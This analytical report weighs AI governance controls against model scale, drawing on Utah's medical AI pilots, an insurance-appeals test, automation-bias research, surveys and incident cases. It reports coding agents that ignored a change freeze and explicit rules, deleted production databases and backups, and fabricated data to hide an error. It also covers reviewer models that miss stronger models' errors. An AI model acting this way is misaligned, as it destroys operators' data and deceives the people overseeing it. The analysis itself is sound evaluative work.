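The contract also establishes who answers for mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. The agreement lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, that companies must carry insurance, and that the office can end a pilot at any time. So the pilot has both the actor and the forums that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

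Two features are weaker. Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the team of physicians that oversees the pilot, and so is less independent than bank regulators expect a challenger to be. And in the final stage, most prescriptions will carry the name of a physician who has not looked at them. If one of these prescriptions causes harm, that physician could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

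In an earlier Utah pilot, oversight changed what an AI system was allowed to do. The company Doctronic began using AI to refill existing prescriptions in January 2026. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

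The pilot continued, but its terms became stricter. Two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, came off the approved list. Under the original contract, the system could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions of any kind. Now it must reach 250 for each group of medicines separately, so blood-pressure prescriptions no longer count towards the total for antidepressants.

There is less evidence that the pilot benefits patients. After about three months, practitioners were still authorising every refill, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits. Because practitioners were authorising every refill, the lack of reported incidents is little indication of how safe the system would be on its own.

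In a presentation to the medical board, the State of Utah said that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. But a clinician who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, so the agreement rate would be more informative if clinicians made their own decisions before seeing the AI's, at least in a sample of cases.

### Eleven insurance appeals

Seck's test of Cognitive Core is one of the few that compare a system with built-in approval against ordinary agents. Seck reports that Cognitive Core decided 10 of 11 insurance appeals correctly, while the two ordinary agents got six and five right. However, the case-by-case results support only nine, five and four correct decisions, respectively.

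The three systems may not have used the same model. Both ordinary agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from Google. Seck does not name the model behind Cognitive Core, but the system's default settings assign a "higher-capability model" to four of its nine step types. Part of Cognitive Core's lead in accuracy may therefore come from a better model, which would be evidence for model scale.

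Cognitive Core suspended seven of the eleven appeals for human review, including both that it had decided wrongly. Suspending seven at random would catch both errors 38 percent of the time (7/11 × 6/10), so this is weak evidence that Cognitive Core can detect its own errors. The four decisions it let through were all correct, but a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about half.

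A few lines of code around a cheap agent would have provided most of the benefit that Seck attributes to the architecture. Overturning a refusal commits the insurer to paying for treatment, so an insurer might reasonably require approval for every overturned refusal. In Seck's results, this rule would have stopped eight of one ordinary agent's 11 decisions and nine of the other's, cutting their silent errors from six and seven to one each. However, a good rule is easier to pick after seeing the results, and these agents were known to overturn refusals too often.

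One appeal shows how Cognitive Core's challenge step, which tests the system's own decisions, can both introduce an error and reveal that a case needs human review. A patient wanted surgery on two levels of the neck, but the evidence supported only one. The system first reached the correct decision, a partial approval, then switched to approving both levels after the challenge step flagged a problem. When the step flagged a problem again, the system sent the case to a person.

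Seck acknowledges that 11 cases are too few for statistical confidence in the accuracy figures. The cases show that software can hold a decision until someone approves it, but not how often that person would notice a mistake, because the test counted an error as caught once the system had sent it for review.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies can do harm, because human approval makes a faulty algorithm look legitimate and shifts the blame to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

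Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, support the concern. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed such studies in healthcare and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion were correct only 20 percent of the time.

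The effect on an approval gate is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *g* the share of its errors that reach a reviewer, and *d* the share of those that the reviewer corrects. The rate of errors that take effect is then

*e*(1 − *gd*)

Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of claims wrong and a person reviews all of them, so that *g* is 1. If reviewers corrected 46 percent of the errors, 5.4 percent of all claims would still be wrong. If they corrected only 20 percent, 8 percent would still be wrong. An approver checking a name against a list would probably do better than a radiologist judging an ambiguous image, but a company can find out only by measuring *d*, for example by slipping known errors into the queue.

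The formula also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. A gate that improves decisions with today's agent could therefore make them worse with a more accurate one. The company might still keep the gate to stop fraud or because the law requires a person to decide, but it could no longer justify the gate by its effect on average accuracy.

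### Audits that change little

A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, is a test of compulsory audits. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Employers without these documents were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without them is ignoring the law or has no duty under it.

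Enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Even with better enforcement, the law would still allow an employer that publishes a bad result to keep using the tool. Published audits help accountability by giving journalists and rejected candidates something to question, but they do not restrict what the software does.

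Evidence that good governance leads to fewer incidents is weaker still. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that, among organisations reporting a breach of their AI models or applications, 97 percent lacked proper access controls for AI. This figure would mean almost nothing if 95 percent of organisations without a breach also lacked such controls, yet it is often taken to mean that controls prevent breaches. Well-governed companies may report more incidents, because they keep the logs needed to detect them. A convincing study would introduce the same control at different times in similar departments and compare their error rates, with someone outside the departments counting the errors.

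### Delay, fatigue and unapproved tools

Controls inside the software add little delay. On the insurance appeals for which Seck gives times, Cognitive Core took five to eight minutes and the ordinary agents took 12 to 83 seconds, a difference an appellant would hardly notice. Human review takes much longer. If an approver spends five minutes on each of 1,000 claims a month, the reviews take 83 hours, about half of a full-time job, not counting the time claims wait in the queue.

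A cautious AI system adds to doctors' work. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Doctronic's system often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to people. This removes an incentive to skip necessary referrals, but it also gives the company little reason to avoid unnecessary ones.

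Reviewers who rarely see an error also become worse at finding one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for particular objects, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Reviewing expense claims is a different task, but an approver who has accepted 99 correct routes in a row is probably not reading the hundredth very carefully. A more accurate agent may therefore reduce the share of errors that its reviewers catch, even if they are as diligent as before.

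Employees who find the approved system too slow may turn to unapproved tools, such as personal chatbot accounts. That use has no owner, approval gate or log. In IBM's report, one in five organisations had suffered a breach involving such tools. Suppose strict controls cut the approved system's error rate from 4 to 1 percent, but staff respond by handling 30 percent of claims with an unapproved tool that gets 12 percent wrong. The overall error rate would rise to 4.3 percent, and the company would have no record of how most of those errors happened.

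## What deployed systems show

Companies that run AI agents have to choose a model and a set of controls, so their choices show what they were willing to rely on. Few publish their results, so it is harder to tell whether they chose well.

### How companies build working agents

The most detailed field study is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from three American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, collected their data between April and November 2025. They interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full use and six in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot.

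Only 29 of these builders ranked their difficulties in the survey, in which every question was optional. Eleven of them (38 percent) put "core technical performance" first, a category that covers reliability, robustness, speed and the ability to handle more users. Just one (3 percent) put transparency and governance first.

Teams dealt with unreliability mainly by restricting what the agent could do. In 68 percent of 60 systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, with some freedom within each task. Another agent investigates software faults with read-only access, so it can write a bug report for an engineer but can't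 change the live system.

Human evaluation was also the most common way to check the systems' work in Pan and colleagues' survey. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question, 23 used human evaluation, 16 used a model as a judge and 13 used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues state that 74 percent of systems depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figures don't show how many teams relied on it most.

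These cautious teams also favored the most capable models. Seventeen of the 20 used closed-source models, and ten named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the strongest at the time. Engineers typically tested the most powerful models they could get and chose based on the results. They considered the running costs negligible compared with the pay of the nurses and senior engineers whose time the agents saved. The other three teams used open models because they had very high volumes or rules against sharing sensitive data.

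### Why both sides can cite the study

An advocate of governance can point out that teams with excellent models still restricted what those models could do. Many of their reliability measures, such as read-only access and mandatory approval, are institutional governance, even if the survey classified them under technical performance. Governance ranked low, but builders were ranking problems by how much trouble they caused, and Pan and colleagues caution that a low rank does not make a problem unimportant. A compliance officer might have ranked the same problems differently.

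An advocate of scale can reply that hardly any team tried to save money by putting strict controls around a weak model. Fourteen of the 20 also used their models without fine-tuning, whereas Yonyou advises preferring a small model trained for the job. The controls teams described were mostly permissions, fixed sequences and approvals, which a company can set up without an ontology.

Nearly all the systems in the study combined a strong model with tight controls, so the results cannot settle whether governance or model scale adds more to trustworthiness.

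Some teams found that a newer model made a working system worse. A team adjusts its prompts, scaffold and tests to how one model behaves, and an upgrade can break them. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason. These cases suggest that a more capable model doesn't improve every system, but they aren't evidence against capability itself, since a team can rewrite its prompts. They also favour controls such as read-only permissions, which work the same with any model, over instructions in a prompt, which may work differently after an upgrade.

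More seriously, the sample leaves out abandoned projects. If 70 percent of abandoned agents had also stopped within ten steps, the step limit would be as common among failures as among successes, and it wouldn't explain why some agents succeeded. The researchers also recruited partly through their own professional networks, and the case study participants were mostly in the Americas. Agents built on the much stronger models of late 2026 may also run longer before anyone intervenes.

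### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) is a far more famous source. It came from Project NANDA, which was then connected with the MIT Media Lab. It opens by stating that 95 percent of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI, and adds that model quality does not seem to be the reason. People who blame organisations rather than models for failed AI projects often cite it.

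The data came from interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. An early Fortune story (2025) that helped spread the figure gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. It also reported that about 5 percent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, a narrower criterion than the one behind the 5 percent in the NANDA chart.

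That chart shows what happened with AI tools built for a specific task, compared with general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT.

| Share of organisations that | Task-specific tools | General-purpose tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented them | 5% | 40% |

The 95 percent includes every organisation outside the 5 percent that succeeded, even the 40 percent that never looked into a task-specific tool. Of the 20 percent that piloted one, a quarter succeeded. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, makes the same objection and concludes that the research did not show that 95 percent of pilots fail. Four out of five organisations that piloted general-purpose tools went on to implement them.

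Even the one-in-four figure is very uncertain. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten piloted a task-specific tool and two or three succeeded. For three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 percent.

The definition of success also changes between the chart and the appendix. Beside the chart, a tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance targets, and the researchers measured financial impact six months after the pilot. Since the fieldwork ran from January to June 2025, any pilot they measured on that schedule must have ended in 2024. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems. BigDATAwire,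 a trade publication, objects that a pilot counted as a failure if it brought some benefit but no sustained rise in profit. MIT later described the work as unpublished and not peer-reviewed.

### Whether it supports governance

Even if the figures were sound, they would not support the claim that governance matters more than scale. Challapally and colleagues list as a myth the belief that "model quality, legal, data, risk" hold AI back. They therefore dismiss governance, which is supposed to solve legal, data and risk problems, along with model quality.

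The NANDA project's explanation is that most tools don't learn from feedback or fit into people's work. Fitting a tool into a company's work is partly an organisational task, but remembering corrections depends on the system's abilities. Yet respondents rated concerns about the quality of the model's output as the second-biggest barrier, after unwillingness to adopt new tools. The project also has a stake in this explanation, because it develops infrastructure for agents that remember and work together, and its report names NANDA among the frameworks it says will help companies succeed.

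One anecdote counts against scale. A corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool kept using ChatGPT for drafts, although the supplier claimed that both used the same underlying technology. If so, the difference lay in the software around the model. But the lawyer preferred the tool with fewer built-in restrictions, so the anecdote doesn't clearly support governance either.

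Another popular finding is that tools bought from or developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for tools built in-house. However, almost the same numbers appear in a table as shares of all deployments. The two figures add up to 100 percent, which shares must do but success rates would do only by coincidence. Challapally and colleagues also warn that companies that choose partners may simply be more capable, a problem that affects most research on governance and success.

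### What larger surveys found

Official surveys and economists' studies have much larger samples, but they disagree even about how many firms use AI.

| Survey | Period | Firms counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | November 2025 to January 2026 | All, each counted equally | 18% |
| US Census Bureau | November 2025 to January 2026 | All, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | All, weighted by employment | 78% |
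| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Firms in four countries | 69% |
| US Census Bureau | Released October 2026 | Those with 250 or more staff | 41% |

The first two figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The Atlanta figure appears in a Federal Reserve comparison of surveys (2026). Willison (2026) calculated the last figure in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* by averaging six rounds of the Census survey. Weighting by employment gives large firms more influence, but it raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 percent. The remaining gap, from 32 to 78 percent, must come from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

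*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, provides the best evidence about effects. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. This figure resembles the NANDA figure but measures effects across the whole firm, so a company that ran one successful chatbot in one department could truthfully report no effect on productivity.

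It also doesn't show that governance or models failed. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but they averaged only an hour and a half a week. In the Census data, 57 percent of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. A tool used so little could hardly change a company's productivity, however good it was. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

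Many firms forgo AI for reasons unrelated to trust. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 63 percent said in the Census survey that it did not apply to their work, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. About 22 percent cited privacy or security. Better governance might persuade some of the second group, but it will not persuade businesses that see no use for AI.

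These surveys all measure use or business results, but the claim about governance concerns whether trust is justified. A company can profit from a system it has no good reason to trust, at least until the system makes an expensive mistake. And a well-governed system can be trustworthy without being worth its cost.

### Why better governance can go with success without causing it

Consultancies often report that firms with good management practices get more from AI. BCG's *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value* draws on more than 500 companies and attributes the gap between leaders and other companies to the quality of execution. It defines leaders as companies that captured at least 75 percent of the value they expected and had at least five uses of AI in operation. It reports that leaders realised more than 2.5 times as much value as their peers, but this is close to circular because BCG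 selected them for the value they had captured. A company with low expectations would also qualify more easily.

A survey by the Cambridge Service Alliance (2026), a University of Cambridge group, and the IT services firm HCLTech comes closer to the question. It links early decisions about data governance, monitoring and human oversight to measurable business value, and includes advice to firms not to deploy before settling these matters. But firms that plan oversight carefully probably plan other things carefully too, and may train their staff better, have cleaner data and choose more suitable projects.

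An invented example shows how large an effect this could create. Suppose 80 of 100 well-managed firms have strong AI governance, as do 20 of 100 badly managed ones. AI projects succeed at 60 percent of the well-managed firms and 20 percent of the badly managed ones, whether or not they have strong governance.

| | Firms | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong governance | 80 well managed, 20 badly managed | 48 + 4 = 52 |
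| Weak governance | 20 well managed, 80 badly managed | 12 + 16 = 28 |

Firms with strong governance would succeed nearly twice as often, even though governance had no effect. A survey would reveal that lack of effect only if it also measured management quality and compared similar firms.

The real data are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI in the first place. The Census researchers found that commercially stronger firms used AI in more functions and tasks. AI may have made those firms stronger, or stronger firms may have had more money and skill to devote to AI. Claims about models have the same problem, since a firm that can afford the best model can usually afford good engineers.

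Asking managers why a project failed does not reliably identify the cause. A manager sees one outcome with one model and one set of controls, and has to guess what would have happened with others. The people involved may also prefer to blame something other than their own decisions or products, such as staff resistance for the executive who bought a tool, or the customer's data for its supplier. In the NANDA survey, respondents rated how often they met each barrier, but a barrier they met often need not be the one that stopped the project.

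The reasons early adopters gave for adopting AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as summarised by the trade publication TechInformed. The comparison was between industries, so it doesn't show that any particular manager was wrong.

### Three deleted databases

Incidents allow a closer look at causes because investigators can ask what would have prevented a particular event. The answers are counterfactual judgements, since nobody has rerun these events with a different model or control. Published incidents are also a skewed sample, because the news covers deleted databases but rarely silent errors in expense reports, and a working control usually leaves nothing to report.

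In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a Replit agent that builds software from instructions in everyday language. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the agent fabricated data that concealed the error. The entry describes the loss as permanent, but Lemkin later reported that he had restored the database, which the agent's messages had described as impossible.

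The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database. A better model would probably have made the deletion less likely, since the newest models in the Princeton reliability study broke written rules much less often than older ones. A separate development database would almost certainly have prevented it, because the agent could not have reached the live one. Amjad Masad, chief executive of Replit, which supplied the agent, apologised publicly and announced that the company was introducing this separation.

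In March 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site for people learning data engineering, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, blamed his own reliance on the agent in a published account. A more capable model might well have avoided the accident by not creating the duplicates. A deletion lock that only a person could remove would probably also have prevented it.

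A month later, a similar accident happened at PocketOS, which runs software for car-rental companies. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone had explicitly asked for them. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), another AI-generated entry, says the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. The agent also deleted the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Rental companies lost three months of reservations, payments and customer records.

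PocketOS therefore had a control against exactly this danger, and it failed. Advocates of governance can reasonably argue that a sentence in a prompt isn't governance if they define governance in advance as limits that software enforces, but not if they stop counting a control as governance only after it fails. The distinction also matters for surveys, because in March PocketOS could have truthfully told a researcher that it had rules against destructive actions by its agents.

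A later model might have asked before deleting anything, and the accident does not show that models are failing to improve. But even a much better model would have left some chance of deletion. If the chance of such an accident in any one session fell by 80 percent while companies ran ten times as many sessions, the number of accidents would still double. A credential without permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion, as long as the agent had no other way in. Backups under a separate account would have saved the data even if the deletion had gone ahead. Nine seconds was too short for anyone watching the agent to step in, so the limit on its access had to be in place beforehand.

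When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The press called this a confession, but the model generated the list after the event, and the list may not describe what led to the deletion. An auditor would learn more from a log of the agent's commands and the permissions it had at the time.

Responsibility was also harder to assign than in Replit's case. The rental companies dealt with PocketOS, which used a Cursor agent running on an Anthropic model, an example of the problem of many hands. PocketOS was the company its customers could question, and it had to restore the service whether or not a supplier shared the blame.

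### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer questions from business owners. The following March, the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising them to break the law. For example, it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and it told shop owners they could refuse cash, which city law generally forbids.

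The rules on tips and cash are public, so a stronger model with access to the city's own web pages would probably have answered many of the questions correctly. The case is therefore a poor fit for the premise that correct answers depend on facts absent from training data.

A control such as pre-launch testing could also have helped. Each city department could have written 50 questions about its own rules and checked the answers, which would probably have revealed such basic errors, though not necessarily rarer ones. The city did warn users that answers might be wrong, but the warning didn't make the answers more accurate.

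Permissions would have helped less here than in the deletion cases, because an engineer can block the deletion of a live database in advance but cannot list every false statement a chatbot might make about New York law. The city could have limited the chatbot to passages that lawyers had approved, but then it would have worked more like a search engine. The safety of free-text advice depends more on the model's ability and on testing than on permissions.

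Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot as a pilot that would improve, and the city kept it online with stronger warnings. He answered to journalists, but a shop owner who followed its advice could still have faced a fine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, by contrast, the airline had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

### Too many repairs at once

In November 2026, a series of outages interrupted US flights, banks, Microsoft's email and a classified network at the National Security Agency. According to a newspaper report relayed in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), bank executives and the agency told Congress that AI models had been finding serious security flaws so quickly that organisations rushed to install patches, which overloaded their systems. A congressional official said organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the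 system was designed for".

The explanation is second-hand and may not cover every outage. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the outages were probably unconnected, although the weaknesses they exposed might have something in common. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also traced some of the outages to faulty fixes for flaws that AI had found.

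If that is right, the models worked, and the failure was in how people acted on the results. A model that found more flaws would probably have made the rush worse, though one that could also write and test safer repairs might have prevented some of the outages. The most relevant control is a staged release, in which an organisation installs a repair on a few machines and watches for problems before installing it on the rest. This would probably have limited the damage, but it takes time, during which attackers with similar models could exploit the flaw.

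Large banks already have procedures for testing changes, but a procedure designed for ten repairs a week can fail when there are fifty. At PocketOS, by contrast, the control was too weak to stop the agent. A company that buys a more capable model may need to expand its testing and review, or accept delays in dealing with some of what the model finds. By mid-November, the banks and the agency had given Congress an explanation, and lawmakers were still trying to establish what had happened.

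## Whether governance and scale can replace each other

Most teams in Pan and colleagues' field study already combined a strong model with tight controls. A company in that position still has to decide which to spend more on. Under the comparison claim, it should favour governance. Under the replacement claim, a small governed model beats a large ungoverned one. Both claims depend on whether a better model makes controls more or less useful.

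### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one lowers the benefit of adding the other, and complements if it raises that benefit. Let *A*(*g*, *s*) be the share of decisions a system gets right, where *g* is 1 with a control and 0 without it, and *s* is 1 for a large model and 0 for a small one. The interaction between them is

*I* = [*A*(1, 1) − *A*(0, 1)] − [*A*(1, 0) − *A*(0, 0)]

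The first bracket is what the control adds to the large model, and the second is what it adds to the small one. A negative *I* means the control and scale are substitutes, and a positive *I* means they are complements.

In an example with invented figures, an expense agent gets 20 percent of claims wrong with a small model and 5 percent with a large one. The table shows how many claims are still wrong after two kinds of review.

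| | No review | Review that corrects 60% of errors | Review that improves with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 8% | 16% |
| Large model | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

In the middle column, the reviewer corrects the same share of errors for both models. Review removes 12 points of error from the small model and 3 from the large one, so *I* is −9 points, which makes review and scale substitutes. The same is true whenever the share is fixed, because review removes *e* × *d*, where *e* is the model's error rate and *d* is the share corrected, and a better model has a lower *e*.

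Substitutes in this sense cannot always replace each other. The small model with review still makes more errors than the large model without it, and would make fewer only if the reviewer corrected more than 75 percent of the small model's errors. A company that can tolerate errors in at most 2 percent of claims needs both the large model and the review.

In the last column, the reviewer works from a summary of the evidence written by the same model. The reviewer corrects only 20 percent of errors with the small model's poor summary, but 90 percent with the large model's good one. Review therefore lowers the small model's error rate by 4 percentage points and the large model's by 4.5, which makes governance and scale slight complements. Because the large model makes a quarter as many errors, the reviewer has to correct more than four times the share of them for review to remove more errors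 than it does with the small model. That is impossible if review already corrects over a quarter of the small model's errors. So if all errors are equally serious, a control that works fairly well on a weak model will usually add less to a much stronger one.

### When one model reviews another

Real reviewers may correct a smaller share of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If every rejection led to a correction, review at these rates would lower the error rate of the small model in the example by 13.6 percentage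 points and that of the large one by less than 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, but the relationship weakened on hard problems. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was little more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters.

Different models also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies built them.

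A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much this matters. If two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

*B* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If an agent accepts 10 percent of false statements, a reviewer accepts 5 percent, and their errors are independent, 0.5 percent of false statements get past both. A correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, raises this to 2.1 percent. In one comparison, based on models' internal activity, choosing a reviewer from a different family of models lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

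An ordinary program that compares a proposed approver with the current list rejects any unlisted name, however convincing the model's reasoning is. Its catch rate therefore stays the same when the company changes models.

### The Institutional Scaling Law

Baciak and Cellucci argue that beyond a certain size, scale itself reduces trust. Their Institutional Scaling Law gives the "fitness" of a model with *N* parameters. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is

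*F*(*N*) = *w*₁[1 − (*N*₁/*N*)^α] + *w*₂*T*₀ exp(−β*N*^γ) + *w*₃Φ(*N*₂/*N*)^δ + *w*₄σ

The four terms measure different things:

- **Capability**, 1 − (*N*₁/*N*)^α, rises with size. The exponent α is 0.076, from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law.
- **Trust**, *T*₀ exp(−β*N*^γ), starts at *T*₀ and falls as the model grows. The constants β and γ determine how fast.
- **Affordability**, Φ(*N*₂/*N*)^δ, falls as a larger model makes each query more expensive. Φ adjusts for the energy used at different levels of numerical precision.
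- **Sovereignty**, σ, is compliance with local demands for control over data and models. It does not depend on size.

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are reference sizes. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₄ add up to 1 and differ between institutions. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) suggests that a regulated European financial institution might give trust a weight of 0.35 and sovereignty 0.30. A model is the best size when the capability gained by making it slightly larger equals the combined loss of trust and affordability. The paper puts this size at about 140 billion parameters for a Silicon Valley startup, 45 billion for a regulated European institution and 23 billion for an emerging economy with little money.

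Baciak and colleagues assume that trust declines as models get larger. The trust term in their formula falls with size because it has a minus sign and positive constants, and no one measured trust in models of different sizes to support this. The "theorem" that capability and trust diverge also assumes that trust falls beyond some size. The best model sizes are not fitted to data either, and the paper leaves "full empirical calibration to future work".

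The framework also requires a capability score between 0 and 1, but it calculates that score by subtracting the loss predicted by OpenAI's law from 1, and the result can fall outside that range. With OpenAI's value of 88 trillion for *N*₁, a model with 140 billion parameters has a loss of 1.63 and therefore a capability of −0.63.

To see how much depends on the trust assumption, hold trust constant. The slope of the curve is then

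d*F*/d*N* = α*w*₁*N*₁^α *N*^(−α−1) − δ*w*₃Φ*N*₂^δ *N*^(−δ−1)

The first part is the gain in capability, and the second is the loss of affordability. The ratio of gain to loss is proportional to *N*^(δ−α). If δ is smaller than α, the ratio falls as models grow, so growth helps until the curve peaks and hurts after that. If δ is larger than α, the curve has a low point instead, so the best model is either the smallest or the largest available.

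An intermediate size therefore remains best only if δ is below 0.076, meaning that a tenfold increase in size lowers the affordability score by less than 16 percent. Such a small drop is hard to believe, because Baciak and colleagues define affordability as the inverse of the cost per query, and a conventional model's computation per word is roughly proportional to its size. That would put δ near 1, so a tenfold increase in size would lower the score by about 90 percent. The peak therefore comes from the assumption about trust.

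Even with that assumption, the law does not show that bigger is always worse beyond the peak. Trust cannot fall below zero, so at very large sizes it can hardly fall any further. If δ is larger than α, the slow gain in capability eventually outweighs the other losses and the curve rises again, though it may never return to its earlier peak.

### Whether larger models are harder to audit

Baciak and Cellucci justify the trust term by saying that larger models are harder to audit. Zhou and colleagues' results partly support this, because reviewers missed more of the stronger models' errors. But a stronger model isn't necessarily larger. Qwen3-32B, most of whose errors went undetected, is smaller than the supposed optimum for a regulated European institution, and the model checking it was more than twice its size.

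The difficulty of an audit also depends on what the auditor examines. Tracing how a model's parameters produced an answer may well be harder in a larger model, but an auditor of LOM-action would replay a log of tool calls, which doesn't involve the parameters. A company that rents a closed model can't inspect its parameters, whatever the model's size. Larger models were also generally better calibrated and safer in the Princeton reliability study, which should make trust rise with size. A direct test would plant the same faults in a small and a large model from one family, then compare how many faults auditors find in each and how long they take.

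### Small specialised models against large general ones

Baciak and Cellucci also argue that a team of small specialised models can beat one very large model. They multiply the team's fitness by

1 + ηρ/√*K*

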